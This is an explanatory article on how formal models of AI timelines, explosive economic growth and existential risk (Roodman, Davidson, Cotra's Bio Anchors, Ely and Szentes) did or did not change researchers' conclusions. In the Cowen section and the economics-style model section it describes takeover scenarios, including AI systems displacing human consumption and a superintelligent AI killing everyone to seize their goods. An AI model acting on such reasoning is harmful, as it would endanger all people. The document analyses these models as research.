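# When explicit models changed researchers' conclusions about AI risk and growth

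## What counts as a model changing a conclusion

Researchers use quantitative models of AI risk and growth, which are sets of equations, to estimate when AI might take over most human work, how much it might speed up the economy, and how likely it is to cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects (existential risk). Economists, philosophers and professional forecasters have built such models. The data behind them are mostly thin, because nobody has yet observed an economy running without human labour or a species losing control of its own inventions. Even so, some people who built these models, and some who only read them, say that a model changed their minds.

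Writing down a model of AI risk or growth may not change what a researcher concludes. Someone who already expects fast AI progress can choose inputs that produce it, and the equations then add only the appearance of rigour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that improvements to its model had shifted its members' views more than new evidence had, which suggests that modelling can change conclusions. But it also said that only some of the model's numbers rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, which leaves room for existing views to shape the results.

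### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, challenged those who warn of AI catastrophe to support their arguments with formal models. In April 2023 he disagreed with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans and had put the probability of doom above 80%. In a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen asked whether he could persuade Hendrycks to lower that estimate to 79%. He also asked how a series of verbal arguments could support so high a number when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models that Hendrycks might have adapted. Cowen wanted such a model to include two things. The first is that people keep and recommend AI systems that please them, so selection should favour pleasing systems, at least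 for a while. The second is that people can set terms for an AI system much as an employer does for staff, and if the system is indifferent to risk, the right contract may get the best possible result from it.

A month later, Cowen extended the complaint to the whole field on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description, which he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case. On air, he said that COVID and climate change have models that anyone can look at, like or dislike, and test against data, but that on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything a person can) and existential risk, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* (2023), a forum post, includes a transcript of the passage. A commenter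 there replied that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already published such a model, but doubted that Cowen would like it.

The best reply came in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge*. One reader imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a mathematical model, testable against data, of the claim that the descendants of chimpanzees may threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth would easily beat a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. To reach the right answer, the modeller would have to speculate about things like the invention of weapons, and the reader suspected that the result would not be the kind of model Cowen wanted.

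That is an argument against demanding tests against data. It is a much weaker argument against demanding stated assumptions, as another comment in the same thread shows. In the video game Factorio, machines mine the ore from which the player builds more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover every ore patch. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can recompile itself repeatedly with heavier optimisation, and each round helps the next a little, but nobody expects runaway improvement from a compiler. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" fits both cases because it doesn't specify how improvement grows with the resources put in, which is where they differ. The commenter offered $300 for an explicit model of that relationship.

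Cowen eventually got a formal model. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which profit-maximising firms use AI to produce things, including more AI. Machines that skew production towards machines can then displace machines that serve consumers. Unless people can see perfectly into the AI systems, consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable competitive equilibrium. Cowen had read a draft by October 2023, and he wrote in response that "we finally have a model of some of these claims" (Marginal Revolution, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He then objected to particular assumptions. He wanted costs to rise as the machines multiply, instead of constant returns to scale, and more contract options than destroying any mutant machine that people detect. He did not say that his own estimate of the danger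 had changed.

### The terms, with a small example

An explicit model is a set of stated assumptions and equations from which a researcher calculates a conclusion, so that others can check or change each step. A simple example is the "semi-informative priors" model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, included it in a review of forecasts that drew on figures from late 2022. Davidson asked when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He treated AI research as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far. In the simplest version, if *p* is the chance of success on the first trial, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1). Setting *p*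 to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for the probability of an event given its record so far.

A parameter is a number put into a model, such as *p* or the year from which to start counting failures. The model output is what the model calculates from its parameters. If each calendar year from 1956, when AI research began as a field, counts as one trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. With an illustrative *p* of 1 in 100, the output for the sixteen years to 2036 is 16/179, or about 9%.

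Sensitivity analysis means varying the parameters to see which ones affect the output most. Changing the starting year from 1956 to 2000 raises this model's output from 9% to 12%. Changing *p* instead raises the output to 20% when *p* is one half and lowers it to 1.5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. People who disagree about the output should therefore debate *p* rather than the starting year.

The median date is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening. Epoch AI put the median date from Davidson's model after 2100. An all-things-considered view is what a person believes after adjusting the model's output for what the model leaves out, and the adjustment can be large. Epoch AI's staff weighted five explicit models by how much they trusted each one and got a combined median date of 2089. They did the same for five judgment-based forecasts, from surveys, forecasting teams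 and individuals, and got 2045. The sources defined the event differently, so the 44-year gap is not an exact measure, but it suggests, as Epoch AI concluded, that people's beliefs drew on a good deal of information or reasoning that none of the models included.

### What a documented case needs

Showing that a model changed a forecaster's mind requires dated statements of her earlier and later views, her own account of why her view changed, and some way to separate the model's effect from that of new evidence.

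The dates matter because people remember their past beliefs poorly. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) gave people a text that supported or opposed what they believed, then asked what they believed now and what they had believed before. Their recollections leaned towards their current beliefs. So someone who changed their mind because of a model may remember having partly agreed with it all along.

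Both statements must also refer to the same quantity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes newspapers, including the Guardian, for comparing the group's old modal (most likely) year with the output of its new model when every parameter is set to its median value. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year is well before its median date. Comparing the two can therefore show a delay of years even if the forecaster has not changed her mind.

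A researcher's own account of why she changed her conclusion is necessary evidence, because no one else can observe her reasoning, but it isn't fully reliable. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies, concludes that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach their judgments, but that their understanding can still be inaccurate or incomplete. The AI Futures Project's log of its members' past forecasts has examples. Eli Lifland lists a move to a median date of 2035 in mid-2024 with the remark "I forget why I updated", and thinks it came partly from spending time around people who expected AI sooner. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and named an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic as the main reason. In the same message, he guessed that the argument convinced him because events had already shaped his intuitions.

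The hard part is separating a model's effect from the effect of other evidence. In December 2024 Lifland moved his timeline three years earlier, to 2032. According to the log, he did so because early versions of a model had predicted shorter timelines than he expected, and because AI systems had scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. He does not say how much of the change came from each.

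A forecaster who has kept her old model can calculate how much of the change in her forecast came from new data and how much came from revising the model. In an invented example, she assumes in early 2024 that AI will match human workers when it scores 100 on some test. The best score so far is 40, and it rises by 4 points a year. By early 2026 the best score is 52 and the pace is 6 points a year, but she has decided that the test was too easy and raised the threshold to 160. She treats the date from each version of the model as her median forecast.

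| Model | Data | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2024 | (100 − 40) ÷ 4 = 15 years | 2039 |
| Old | 2026 | (100 − 52) ÷ 6 = 8 years | 2034 |
| New | 2026 | (160 − 52) ÷ 6 = 18 years | 2044 |
| New | 2024 | (160 − 40) ÷ 4 = 30 years | 2054 |

Her published date moved from 2039 to 2044 even though AI progress had exceeded her expectations, which a reader couldn't tell from those two dates alone. Running the new data through the old model brought the date forward by five years, and switching to the new model then pushed it back by ten. As a check on the method, the last row shows the changes in the opposite order. When the model changes first, it delays the date by fifteen years, and the new data then brings it forward by ten. The total is a five-year delay either way, but the size of each effect depends on the order, so a careful account gives both orders. Here the model makes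 the date later and the data makes it earlier in both orders, so she can safely attribute the delay to the model.

Even then, evidence may have changed the researcher's conclusion through the structure of the model rather than through the figures she entered. For example, she may have raised the threshold because she had watched systems with high scores fail at ordinary office work.

### Beliefs, arguments and decisions

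A changed belief is a change in a researcher's all-things-considered view, such as a different median date or probability of catastrophe. A changed argument is a lesser change, in which the researcher has a new case for the same view.

*A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, written as an answer to Cowen, is a clear instance. It starts from the textbook model of an exchange economy, in which each consumer owns some goods and trades at market prices for the bundle they like best. The author makes one consumer a superintelligent AI and gives it the option, before trading starts, to kill everyone else and take their goods. The AI's budget is the value of its own goods if it declines and the value of all goods if it accepts. There is then always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone else, and no other equilibrium leaves it better off. The author admits that adding this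 option feels "almost like cheating" and does not expect the model to radically change anyone's beliefs.

The model does somewhat more than dress up the argument, because a sceptic who accepts the equations has to say which assumption fails in reality. The sceptic might say that AI will be unable to kill everyone, that its designers will give it goals that rule out killing, or that systems like today's do not maximise anything. Each answer leads to a different dispute, and the author's stated aim was to find out which one the sceptics wanted to have. Similarly, Cowen could dispute specific assumptions in his response to Ely and Szentes, whereas before he had only been able to ask for some.

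A model can change someone's decision without changing their estimates, or the reverse. A foundation might put the risk of catastrophe at 5% before and after reading a model, but still move its grants because the model assigned a higher value to an extra year of warning. A forecaster might make her median date a decade earlier and keep doing the same job.

### Whether a revision held up

People say of a revised conclusion that it "held up" in at least three senses, and the senses need not agree.

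Others may have reproduced the result, meaning they got the same output from the same equations and parameters. This catches errors in algebra and code but doesn't test the assumptions. A graduate student in economics can reproduce the killing equilibrium without learning whether an AI could carry out the killing.

Cases also differ in whether the result survived the correction of errors. Suppose the forecaster's new threshold of 160 was a typo for 106. The corrected model gives 2035, one year later than the old model gives on the same data, so nine of the ten years that the new model had added disappear. A model did change her mind, and the change was well documented, but the result behind it did not survive the correction.

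Finally, events may have borne out the new conclusion. The AI Futures Project recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and that in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. The year 2010 passed without human-level AI, and 2040 has not arrived yet. This check hardly works for estimates of extinction risk. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1%, the chance of getting through a decade is about 90%; at 0.1%, it is about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower rate by odds of only 1.1 to 1, which should not change anyone's estimate much.

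Any collection of such cases also has a selection problem, because people write about the times they changed their minds. Psychologists faced the same problem when they looked for colleagues who had lost faith in their own published findings. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* describes an open call for signed statements, which could reach only those willing to come forward, and an anonymous survey that ran alongside it. Readers who work through a model of AI risk and don't change their minds usually don't write about it, so they will be counted only in studies that record a whole group's beliefs before and after the argument.

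## Extrapolating economic history to explosive growth

Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked whether growth might reach 30% a year this century, which would double the economy every two or three years. Davidson, whose semi-informative priors model appeared above, built on a statistical model by David Roodman, his colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Both started from the fact that 3% growth is recent. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. If growth has sped up for most of human history, a forecaster could project that acceleration forward instead of assuming steady growth.

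### An equation that reaches infinity

Let *Y* be gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The simplest model of accelerating growth is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

where *s* sets the overall pace and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, g = sY^B. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and the economy grows exponentially. If *B* is above zero, the growth rate rises as output rises.

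The quantity *x* = Y^(−B) shows how long this can go on. By the chain rule, dx/dt = −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt, and substituting the equation for dY/dt gives dx/dt = −Bs, so *x* falls by the same amount every year. If output starts at Y₀, *x* reaches zero and *Y* becomes infinite after Y₀^(−B)/(Bs) years, or 1/(B × g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate.

With *B* at 0.55 and growth starting at 3% a year, output in the model becomes infinite after 1/(0.55 × 0.03) years, or about 60. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. The first takes 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 60 years. Growth passes 30% a year about six years before output becomes infinite.

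No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must stop being true before the date it gives. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) recounts that population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model is being applied in conditions where a factor it omits becomes important. One such factor is delay, since the equation assumes that every innovation spreads instantly. Allowing for delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. Another factor is the supply of energy and natural resources. When Roodman simulated an economy that depletes its resources as it grows, the explosion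 turned into a collapse. The simulation also held people's behaviour fixed, although they would presumably react to an explosion or a collapse. The equation's date is therefore unreliable, but it still suggests that growth should speed up if the old pattern continues.

### Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of output

Roodman estimated *B* from a series of GWP figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars at the start of the series, and it was $73.6 trillion at the end. Each figure is world population multiplied by average income. For 10,000 BCE he assumed 4 million people living at subsistence, on $400 a year each. Estimates of average income before 1500 exist for only a few dates, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income had grown in proportion to population.

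Most earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve to historical data on output and treated deviations from it as error. But a plague or an early invention affects all later output, because growth depends on the level of output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore added depreciation and a stream of random shocks to the equation, using mathematics that economists had developed for pricing financial options. He then looked for the parameters that make each observation most likely given the one before it, a method called maximum likelihood. After 1950, he preferred one observation per decade to one per year, because short-term fluctuations in annual data might hide the long-term trend.

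The preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date of the blow-up is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman had hoped that the random shocks would make an infinite future possible but not inevitable, but starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. That figure assumes that the equation is right and does not account for the chance that it is wrong.

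| Data | *B* | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Another economist's GWP series, stopped at 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Two rows of the table allow the check described earlier because they use the same model with different data. With data up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved it sixteen years later, to 2047. The other series that stops at 2000 gave 2022, which has already passed. Roodman also tried average income per person, but the model failed to fit that series, and the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

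The explosion date moves later because recent growth has been slower than the model predicts. Ignoring random shocks, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires growth in 2019 of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, about double the actual rate. Roodman found the same problem when he fitted the model only to the data before each observation and compared the observation with the resulting forecast. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts and the four observations since 1990 were low, whereas the errors would be scattered at random if the model were right.

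The version of the paper posted in May 2026 still has the June 2020 text and the 2047 median. The gap has probably widened since 2020. On a curve heading for 2047, output would be nearly 70% higher in 2026 than in 2019 and growing at almost 9% a year. At 3% annual growth, it would be 23% higher. As long as growth stays at 3%, the simple formula keeps giving the same 60 years from the current year.

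### Why growth might accelerate, and why it stopped

Roodman also argued that the equation has a basis in theory as well as fitting the data, because it is a special case of the growth models that economists teach. His example has four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology), and one unit of each produces one unit of output. Suppose that in the first generation people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. Better technology doubles it again, because everyone can use an idea at once, so output is 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the second generation adds 4 units to each input instead of 1, raising it from 2 to 6. Three times the ordinary inputs and three times the technology give nine times the output, or 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

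Robert Solow, whose 1950s model set the standard for the field, avoided this by letting technology and labour grow at fixed rates that output does not affect. Growth in his model is steady because of that assumption. The assumption was reasonable for explaining a century of steady growth in rich countries, but the model can't be used to predict whether growth will stay steady.

In one illustrative version of Roodman's model, growth can still explode even if new ideas get harder to find, because the rest of the economy supplies ever more resources for research. A parameter measures how existing technology affects the return on further research, with negative values meaning that each advance makes the next one harder. Recent American data suggest a value of around −3, and growth in this example explodes for any value above −9.

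That result requires every input to increase with output, including the number of people, and in rich countries population no longer does. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used this to explain why GWP growth has sped up greatly over 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke with the demographic transition, when richer families began having fewer children. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that, when ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population. The theory that predicts explosive growth when the loop is intact is therefore also consistent with 150 years without acceleration.

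AI could close the loop again, because if software and robots can do what workers and researchers do, an economy can turn output into more labour by building it, much faster than by raising children. Davidson asked how likely growth above 30% a year is by 2100. Open Philanthropy wanted an answer because it was deciding how much to spend on risks from AI, and another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had defined transformative AI as AI that pushes GWP growth to 20–30% a year. She put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. Davidson reports that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043.

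One of these arguments can fail while the other holds. Roodman gets his date by projecting past growth forward, using an equation that doesn't include AI. Davidson's explanation implies that this projection shouldn't work while the loop is broken, which fits the slow growth since 1990. It also makes the forecast depend on whether AI can replace human labour.

### Garfinkel's objection to the data

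Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) disputes the claim that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around it, but thinks a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long-standing trend. He had researched premodern growth as a hobby project, and wrote most of the critique before Roodman published.

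Much of Garfinkel's case is about where the numbers come from. The economist Michael Kremer published the classic argument for accelerating growth in 1993, and Garfinkel traced his population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman took his population figures from the same historical atlas as Kremer and used them to fill gaps in the income data, so his GWP series has the same weakness. When Roodman tested for bad data, cutting the oldest figures by almost two thirds, with smaller cuts towards the present, moved the median date only to 2050, and raising them by the same factor moved it to 2043. But that test assumes all the errors point the same way. It doesn't cover errors that differ from one century to the next, which could create or hide an acceleration.

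In the comments on the post, Garfinkel reports fitting an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700. He could not rule out values of *B* from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means constant growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate, so those data alone do not distinguish between the two.

His main opponent there was a commenter he addresses as Paul, probably the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom he thanks for comments on an earlier version. Paul argued that growth must have sped up, because a constant rate would imply an absurdly large population in the year 0. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, from Roodman's 4 million people to 52 billion. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the earlier increase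 would be a hundredfold, to 400 million people, which is far less absurd. Paul accepted that an error of this size was plausible and that the data from the year 0 to 1500 therefore proved little.

He still thought continuous acceleration was more likely. A model with separate growth phases needs a starting date and a growth rate for each phase, and with that many parameters it should fit the data better than it does. It also fits the data after 1500 badly, and those are the best data available. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not follow a neat curve, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had boosted population in a way that may never recur. He eventually called the two stories "at least comparably plausible".

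Roodman objected in the same thread that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether growth rises in exact proportion to output (*B* = 1), whereas any *B* above zero leads to infinity. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over.

Even if economic history is best described as a series of separate growth phases, that does not support a forecast of steady growth. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled history this way, with each phase much faster than the last. Extrapolating from the two or three past transitions, he expected the next phase within about a century, with output doubling every two weeks or less. That is hardly enough data to predict when another transition will come or how fast growth will be afterwards. But the past transitions show that the growth rate has changed before, which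 makes it harder to assume that 3% growth is permanent.

### Tasks that hold growth back

Charles Jones, an economist who has also modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction risk, commented on drafts of Roodman's paper. He and Christopher Tonetti have since worked on a different weak point, the tasks that are hard to automate and so limit growth. This concerns how the inputs to production combine, rather than anything about the year 1500. Roodman's theoretical model multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a fixed power, so an abundance of one can always make up for a shortage of another. That isn't possible if production requires every task to be done.

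In a hypothetical economy, each unit of output needs ten hours of work, and AI learns to do nine of them at no cost. People move to the remaining hour's work, and output rises tenfold. After that, output grows only as people get better at that last task. An economy growing at 30% a year would complete the tenfold increase in about nine years. If only one hour in a hundred can't be automated, the increase is a hundredfold and takes about eighteen years at the same rate.

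So the remaining tasks limit output, and whether growth becomes explosive before output reaches that limit depends on how fast automation proceeds. If AI takes fifty years to learn the nine hours of work, the tenfold increase adds less than 5% a year. Research has similar limits, since a laboratory with unlimited AI scientists may still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish. Holden Karnofsky, another colleague of Roodman's, cites Davidson's report in *A note on historical economic growth* and notes that most growth models produce an explosion if AI completely automates both research and the production of goods. Someone who expects people to keep doing a few tasks for decades can accept those models and still expect modest growth.

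### Whose conclusions changed

None of the three Open Philanthropy researchers gives a dated earlier estimate to compare with a later one. Roodman writes that he came to appreciate how unstable any system is when its growth rises with its size. He also says he now understands more fully why his employer thought the range of possible futures was wide. His employer already held that view, so this is a changed argument. By the time he replied to Garfinkel, he believed that mixing even a tiny weight on his own model into a conventional forecast of stagnation raises the odds of extreme outcomes. He also believed that the mixture's expected value of future output is infinite, because his model's is. This last step proves too much, since it works equally well with a weight of one in a billion. People disagree about the size of the weight, and he doesn't give one.

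Davidson says he spent much of his early work on the report analysing Roodman's model, which shows that the model shaped his question. We have no earlier probability from him, so in his case too we can only say that the argument changed.

Karnofsky came closer to estimating how much the model affected his conclusions. In a 2021 series of blog posts, he had argued that this could be the most important century in history, and had cited Roodman's projection. In his note, he writes that if better data showed that growth had not accelerated continuously, his conclusions would still look "about right", though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. He used economic history mainly to answer people who demand exceptional evidence for any forecast that breaks with constant growth, and a history of separate growth phases serves that purpose nearly as well.

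Paul's comments contain the clearest report of a changed belief. He says that historical extrapolation leaves him at "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will take off soon. He still considers this a very important update from the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, which he might otherwise have taken very seriously. As a result, he looks at what is happening in technology instead of dismissing the possibility in advance. He doesn't say whether he ever held the other view, so this isn't a documented case either. He adds that he would stay at "maybe, maybe not" even if he came to agree with all of Garfinkel's evidence.

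## Forecasting AI from computing power: the Bio Anchors model

Extrapolating economic history suggests that growth might take off, but it doesn't show which technology would cause this or when that technology will be ready. In a report for Open Philanthropy, which she posted online in September 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Nobody knows how much computation that is, so her model, known as Bio Anchors, estimates it from biological comparisons, such as the amount a human brain performs or the amount evolution performed to produce one.

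The model gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI and a 15% chance of it by 2036. Cotra wrote two years later that these numbers had also been roughly her overall view. This shows what she believed before she changed her mind, and when, which is rare among these cases.

### Pricing a brain-sized network

The blogger Scott Alexander explained the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). It measures computation in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated for Open Philanthropy that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. A middle figure of 10^15 comes from counting about 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second and performing about one FLOP each time. Cotra assumed that an AI would need ten times as much computing power to match the brain, because human designs are usually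 somewhat less efficient than natural ones.

Training a network takes far more computation than running it. A network that performs 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 10^15 adjustable connections, compared with 10^11 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Cotra estimated that this network would need about 22 trillion training examples, based on how much data smaller networks had needed. The computation required for each example depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback, which Cotra called the horizon. Feedback takes about a second for a gambler at a slot machine but may take ten years for the founder of a company. With a horizon of half a minute, each example takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, and 22 trillion of them take about 7 × 10^30. Cotra's median for short tasks was 10^31, and tasks that take hours or years need thousands or millions of times more.

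She also tried comparisons that don't start from a brain-sized network. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^24 FLOP in the billion seconds it takes to grow up. GPT-3 took almost that much to train and was not transformative, and Cotra's median for this comparison was 10^28. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 FLOP per second for each, which gives 10^41. She used 10^5, the figure for a nematode worm, for every animal because all other animals add so little to the total. Finally, she considered a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but with a long horizon.

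| Comparison | Weight | FLOP needed in 2020 | Need halves every | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | about 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | about 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | about 10,000-fold |
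| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | about 100,000-fold |

The weights reflect how plausible Cotra found each comparison. They add up to 90%, leaving 10% of the probability outside the six. The last two columns show her allowance for algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that reach the same result with less computation.

The rest of the model estimates when someone could afford enough computation to meet each requirement. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of GDP. By 2036 a dollar would buy about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, and a $45 billion run would use about 4 × 10^29. Better algorithms would by then have lowered the requirement for short tasks to about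 3 × 10^29, so the run would be just large enough. The same rough arithmetic gives about 2044 for medium tasks. Cotra gave each requirement a wide range of possible values, so the model produces a probability for every year instead of a single date. Her forecast is the weighted average of these probabilities across the requirements.

### Why one growth rate dominates

Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI system, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander wrote that Cotra had forecast it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's data. He put the gap between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI at a factor of about 10^12.

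Crossing that distance takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, at 3.6-fold annual growth, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. An error in the computing requirement changes the forecast less. If transformative AI needs a thousand times more computation than expected, the faster growth rate makes up the difference in three years. This is why the strange comparisons with worms and genomes distorted the forecast little. Alexander found that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

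Most of the error in the growth rate came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure is 3 times. Correcting only that number cuts the 22 years to 13, compared with 18 if only the growth in physical computation is corrected.

At 3.6-fold growth a year, the twelve orders of magnitude take 22 years from 2020, which gives 2042, a decade before the report's median of 2052. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 combine to only about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they take 32 years.

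This simple calculation also ignores the ceilings in the last column of the table. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they reach a ceiling of a thousandfold improvement in a little over six years. In the rough arithmetic above, the date for medium tasks then stays at about 2044, because whether algorithmic progress is fast or slow, it reaches its ceiling before there is enough money and hardware. Alexander writes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones, but that seems right only if the ceilings are removed too.

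Readers who experimented with the model could easily miss how much the growth rate mattered. In his 2022 review, Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, made chips improve more slowly and made algorithms improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He took this as a sign that the assumptions didn't matter much, but some of his changes made the date later and others made it earlier, so they partly offset each other.

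### An estimate from six image classifiers

Cotra wrote in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation each of six leading image-classification programs from 2012 to 2019 needed to match the 2012 program, AlexNet. The last needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

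Cotra had some supporting evidence from elsewhere. The running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. Paul Christiano told her that an older survey of six fields implied halving times of 13 to 36 months, though she had not examined the survey in detail.

She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards training transformative AI. Such a system might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust the number the other way.

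A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. So the adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and Epoch AI's 3 on a logarithmic scale, and the choice of study accounts for the rest. Alexander attributes that larger part to the age of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings. Later work showed that measured progress can be ten times faster on harder tasks. Hernandez and Brown had also reported faster progress for some language and game-playing systems.

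### Crox's rerun with newer data

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer data into a model that Davidson had published in 2023, which builds on Bio Anchors and lets AI speed up AI research. Crox raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. Alexander reports that with Epoch AI's numbers the model gives a date of 2030. But Crox also lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, to fit his judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research.

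| Changes to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. Whichever change is applied first, the judgment about current AI systems moves the date more (six to eight years) than the measured growth rates do (four to six). Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to base on data. The growth rates show that Bio Anchors was too slow, but the 2030 date also depends on the 2.5% estimate.

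### Cotra's move to 2040

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons in rough order of importance, and the first were changes to how she modelled the problem.

Most importantly, she lowered her threshold for how capable the AI had to be. She had pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build AI that could do the rest. In her example, human researchers are ten years away from building an AI scientist when they get AI developers that speed up their work tenfold, so the wait shrinks to one year.

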